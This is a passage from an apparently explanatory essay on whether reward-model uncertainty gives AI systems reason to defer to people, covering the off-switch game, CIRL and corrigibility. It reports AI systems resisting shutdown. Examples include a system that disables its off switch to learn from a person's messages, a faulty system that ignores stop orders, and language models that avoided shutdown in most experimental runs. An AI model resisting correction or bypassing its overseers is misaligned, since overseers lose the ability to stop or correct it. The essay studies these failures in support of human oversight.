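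Telling these situations apart requires an audit, in which people check a random sample of the cases that the system handled alone. In the example, 970 accepted cases contain 20 errors. Checking 100 of them has an 89% chance of finding at least one error, but it gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Finding two errors, for instance, is compatible with any rate from about 0.2% to 7%. Auditors who find no errors in 59 cases can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, but they need 598 cases without an error to be as confident that it is below 0.5%.

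The auditors' judgement also has to be independent of the reward model, or they will approve the same mistakes.

Random audits also supply labels that uncertainty-based review can't. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain responses to people and adding their answers to the preference data. If those were the only new labels, the reward model would improve on cases where uncertainty was already high, but the data would never include the 20 errors on which every model agreed. A random audit can find some of those errors, and retraining on the corrected examples may stop the reward model from repeating them.

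## Whether uncertainty gives an AI system reason to defer

Developers impose a review threshold from outside, and a capable system might find ways around it. Uncertainty about what people want could give the system its own reason to leave decisions to them.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a game between one person and one AI system. The system is considering an action that would be worth U to the person. The person knows U, while the system has only a probability distribution over it. By design, the system seeks the best outcome for the person, and it has three options:

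- It can act at once without asking, which is worth E[U], the average of U over its beliefs.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows the action or switches the system off.

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The outcome is worth U in the first case and 0 in the second, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, deferring is never worse than acting without deferring, which is worth E[U], or not acting, which is worth 0. It is strictly better than both whenever the system assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

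In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel, and its value to the traveller is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the traveller approves with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The assistant still has a reason to ask, but a much weaker one, because asking now adds only 0.5 instead of 8.

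### How the reason shrinks with the error bar

If the system's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

E[max(U, 0)] = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. With a mean of 0.5, acting at once is always worth 0.50, but the value of deferring depends on σ:

| Standard deviation | Value of deferring | Gain over acting |
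|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.698 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 0.542 | 0.042 |
| 0.25 | 0.502 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.000000005 |

Halving the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the gain from asking to about a twentieth. Asking also takes someone's time. If we value that time at 0.01, the system has a reason to ask only when its standard deviation is above about 0.34.

A method that understates the spread can therefore remove the reason to defer. With the bonus of 0.4 for ten footnotes, letting a rational person decide gains 0.036 under the true posterior. The gain appears to be only 0.0017 with the error bar from *RewardUQ*'s Bayesian linear head, and practically zero with the error bar from SGD jitter. If asking the person subtracts 0.01 from the gain, the system would ask only if it used the true posterior.

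Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI system is most useful when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior. Widening every error bar beyond that point strengthens the system's incentive to wait but lowers the value it produces, and that value falls faster when the system has more actions to choose from.

### People who make mistakes

The argument so far assumes a person who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They model an imperfect person as allowing the action with probability sigmoid(U/β). The person hardly ever errs when β is close to zero and decides almost at random when β is very large. With β = 1, this probability is the Bradley-Terry formula with U in place of the gap between two scores.

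Compared with acting at once, deferring to this person gains

−E[U / (1 + e^(U/β))]

For normal beliefs with a positive mean, deferring is better than acting only if σ² > 2βμ. When σ² = 2βμ, the gain from deferring is zero because the contributions of U and −U cancel.

In the first row of the table, σ² and 2βμ are both 1 if β = 1, so a person as noisy as an ordinary rater cancels the whole gain of 0.198. For the footnote bonus, even under the true posterior, deferring is better only if β is below 0.21. A person with β = 0.21 would choose the better answer 87% of the time when the gap is 0.4, compared with 60% for a Bradley-Terry rater. The SGD error bar understates the standard deviation sevenfold, so the system would defer only to people with β below 0.004, a limit about fifty times stricter.

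*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any kind of human error, and finds that the system's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is boundedly rational, a system will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

Neth points out that the system might also mishear a perfectly rational person. Suppose that in the second hotel example there is some chance that a "yes" arrives as a "no" or the reverse. If that chance exceeds about 1.2%, booking without asking is better. In the first example, where the assistant is less sure, the chance would have to exceed 31%.

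Even a rational person who communicates perfectly may lack information that the system has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a person who wants to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI system knows which version the deletion code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

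| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI system always waits, the person's best choice is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the system instead runs the older code at once and waits only with the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. The system therefore does best by bypassing a perfectly rational person half the time. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the system defer less.

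### Wrong beliefs

All these calculations use the system's own beliefs about U, which may be wrong in ways it can't detect. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them how much a person cares about each feature of an action. When the robot's model was right and the person sometimes erred, it did better by occasionally disobeying than by following every order. When its model lacked some of the features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features in its model made it more obedient and did no lasting harm.

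They also tested a safeguard. The robot obeyed its first ten orders and used them to estimate how often it would follow an order if that order were the only one it had seen. A robot whose model has the right features should nearly always do so. If the estimate was noticeably lower, the robot treated its model as wrong and kept obeying. This improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

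An ensemble of reward models can have the same defect. If every model in the ensemble lacks a feature that people care about, disagreement among the models may give an AI system little reason to ask for human input.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the class of games in which a system helps a person whose reward only the person knows.) A safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. In one system out of ten, a programming error flips a sign, so the system calculates the risky action as worth 2 or 54. The system is still uncertain what the person wants, but every possibility it considers favours the risky action, so an order to stop cannot change its choice. In 5% of all cases, the error leads to a loss of 50, which lowers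 the average payoff by 2.5, more than the system could ever gain.

If the programmers instead hard-code the system to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and then switch off any system that ignores the order. The average payoff becomes 0.9. But the problem returns if the faulty system can reach its goal by a route where nobody can switch it off.

### When there is nothing left to learn

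Learning can also remove the reason to defer. The essay *updated deference* calls this the problem of fully updated deference. A system defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. But if their behaviour reveals what they know, the system could do better than by deferring if it studied that behaviour, updated its beliefs and then acted on its own. A system that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown even before it has learned anything.

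If the system's belief about U has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the person has β = 1, acting at once and deferring are both worth 0.50. If the system could instead disable its off switch, read the person's old messages until it knew U, and then act only if U was positive, that would be worth 0.70. The off-switch game excludes this option because the person's decision is the only source of information, a limitation Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their paper's conclusion.

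Making the system believe that it can't learn from people doesn't give it a reason to defer to them. Their decisions are worth deferring to only if they carry information about U, and in that case the system can learn from them. If no observation could tell the system more about U, it gains nothing by asking and takes the action with the highest expected U under its current beliefs.

A longer game creates a similar incentive. In an example from *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, the game lasts 100 rounds and the system has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. The system infers that the first action is bad, but it stays on because the second might be good and 99 rounds remain. Giving the person a separate "wait" command fixes this case, because an order to shut down then implies that the second action is bad too.

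The natural reply is that a system no longer needs to defer once it has correctly learned what people want. A commenter on that essay accepts this, and sees the danger in a wrong model of how people's actions reflect their values, or a prior that excludes their true values. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour but not about the paperclips, so asking people would correct only the colour.

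When a reward model has a very large dataset, its error bars imply that it has almost nothing left to learn. With 6 million comparisons, the posterior standard deviation of the footnote bonus would be only 0.041. If the raters were hurried and never checked the footnotes, that error bar would give a system no reason to ask whether they would still approve after reading them.

### Doubt about the training procedure

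Disagreement between ensemble members also doesn't capture doubt about whether the training procedure was right. For example, quick choices between pairs may be the wrong data, or the network's output may be the wrong measure of value. Developers use data and architecture to communicate what they want, and training can produce the same misinterpretation with every new seed.

Suppose developers could train on quick choices, on choices made after an hour of checking, or on experts' ratings. These procedures put the footnote bonus at 0.4, 0 and −0.3 respectively, and within each one the seeds differ by a standard deviation of 0.05. Someone who considered the procedures equally plausible would have a total standard deviation of 0.29, almost six times that of an ensemble from any one of them. But held-out data can't determine how much weight each procedure should get, because each could do well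 on data of its own kind.

Inverse reward design addresses part of this problem. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about the reward the designer intended, given the situations the designer had in mind:

P(stated reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × average intended reward of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training)

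Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. In the main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map has no lava, so the stated reward doesn't penalise it. On that map, the robot would behave the same whether the intended reward penalised lava or ignored it, so both possibilities explain the stated reward equally well. The robot therefore stays as uncertain about lava as it was under its prior.

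In the tests, 5% of each new map was lava. A robot that took the stated reward literally often drove through it. A robot that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst plausible reward mostly avoided it, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor readings. Results were worse when the reward depended on a classifier with categories only for dirt, grass and targets, because it could label lava as a target.

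The same caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that it would be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer further questions. Their method also assumes that the designer's errors are random. Applying a similar method to hurried raters would require a good model of how haste distorts their choices, and an error in that model could again make the system confident and wrong.

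### From an error bar to conduct

A good error bar affects a system's behaviour only if the system takes it into account when planning. In an appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot maximising its average reward behaves as if it had no uncertainty, because averaging over possible rewards is the same as using the average reward. They therefore had to add worst-case planning. This needs a reference point, such as the robot's usual behaviour in training, because each possible reward includes an arbitrary constant that would otherwise affect which one looks worst.

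A policy trained on a reward model has even less access to the uncertainty. Suppose five reward models score an answer and the training reward is their mean score. The policy gets the same update if all five scores are 0.5 as it does if they are −1, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. Subtracting a penalty for spread lowers the reward in the second case, so the policy learns to give such answers less often. It learns to ask a person about them only if it tries asking during training and asking gets a higher reward than the alternatives.

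Even then, the policy learns a habit of asking about prompts like those in training. The reward models usually don't run after deployment, so their disagreement about a new prompt can't affect what the policy does. Developers could keep them running and have a separate program hold back any answer whose reward scores vary widely. But then the program defers, and the policy itself may have no tendency to.

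The off-switch theorem is about an agent that has beliefs about U, updates them correctly and chooses the option with the highest expected value. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer architecture obviously corresponds to this decision rule. A policy can also pursue something other than its training reward, as the game-playing agent did when it ran past the coin. Good calibration in a reward model's uncertainty therefore isn't evidence that the policy will accept correction.

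### Deference by training or by rule

Developers can also train or require deference directly. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training could plausibly make deference a stable tendency. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts changes to that goal. The paper notes that the off-switch result applies only to a system that already tries to serve a person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

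*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that maximising a single reward can't guarantee every standard requirement for accepting correction in all environments where the system can also tamper with that reward. The paper therefore separates deference from the task by giving safety its own rewards, which take strict priority. If networks learn these rewards, though, the learned rewards can also be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

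In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad defends the view that uncertainty can give an AI system reason to defer. He argues that an urgent request to shut down is strong evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so a system that cares about people's preferences would have reason to comply. He also objects that a direct method, training agents to be neutral about how long they keep running, makes them perform worse. In one small game, an agent can press a button to gain three more steps and collect more coins. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins are available. Some of this loss comes from requiring neutrality, and a system that simply obeyed an order to stop could avoid that part.

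Experiments suggest that clear instructions strongly affect whether language models allow shutdown. Thorstad describes one by Schlatter and colleagues, who warned thirteen models partway through a series of mathematics problems that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Three models from 2025 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow it cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated shutdown avoidance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Training to follow instructions is a simpler explanation for these results than models treating the instructions as evidence about what people want, though that is possible in principle.

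A clear advantage of uncertainty is that it can prompt a system to ask before anyone has noticed a problem. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies another way to decide when to involve a person, allocating limited oversight without using uncertainty about preferences. Direct training, by contrast, may fail in situations unlike those in training, and the system may never raise a concern by itself.

The case for a direct requirement to obey is stronger for orders to stop. People are most likely to need such an order when the system is confident and wrong, which is when the argument from uncertainty fails. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the reward function or the prior is badly wrong. If someone tells a system to stop adding useless footnotes, it should stop, however sure it is that people like them.
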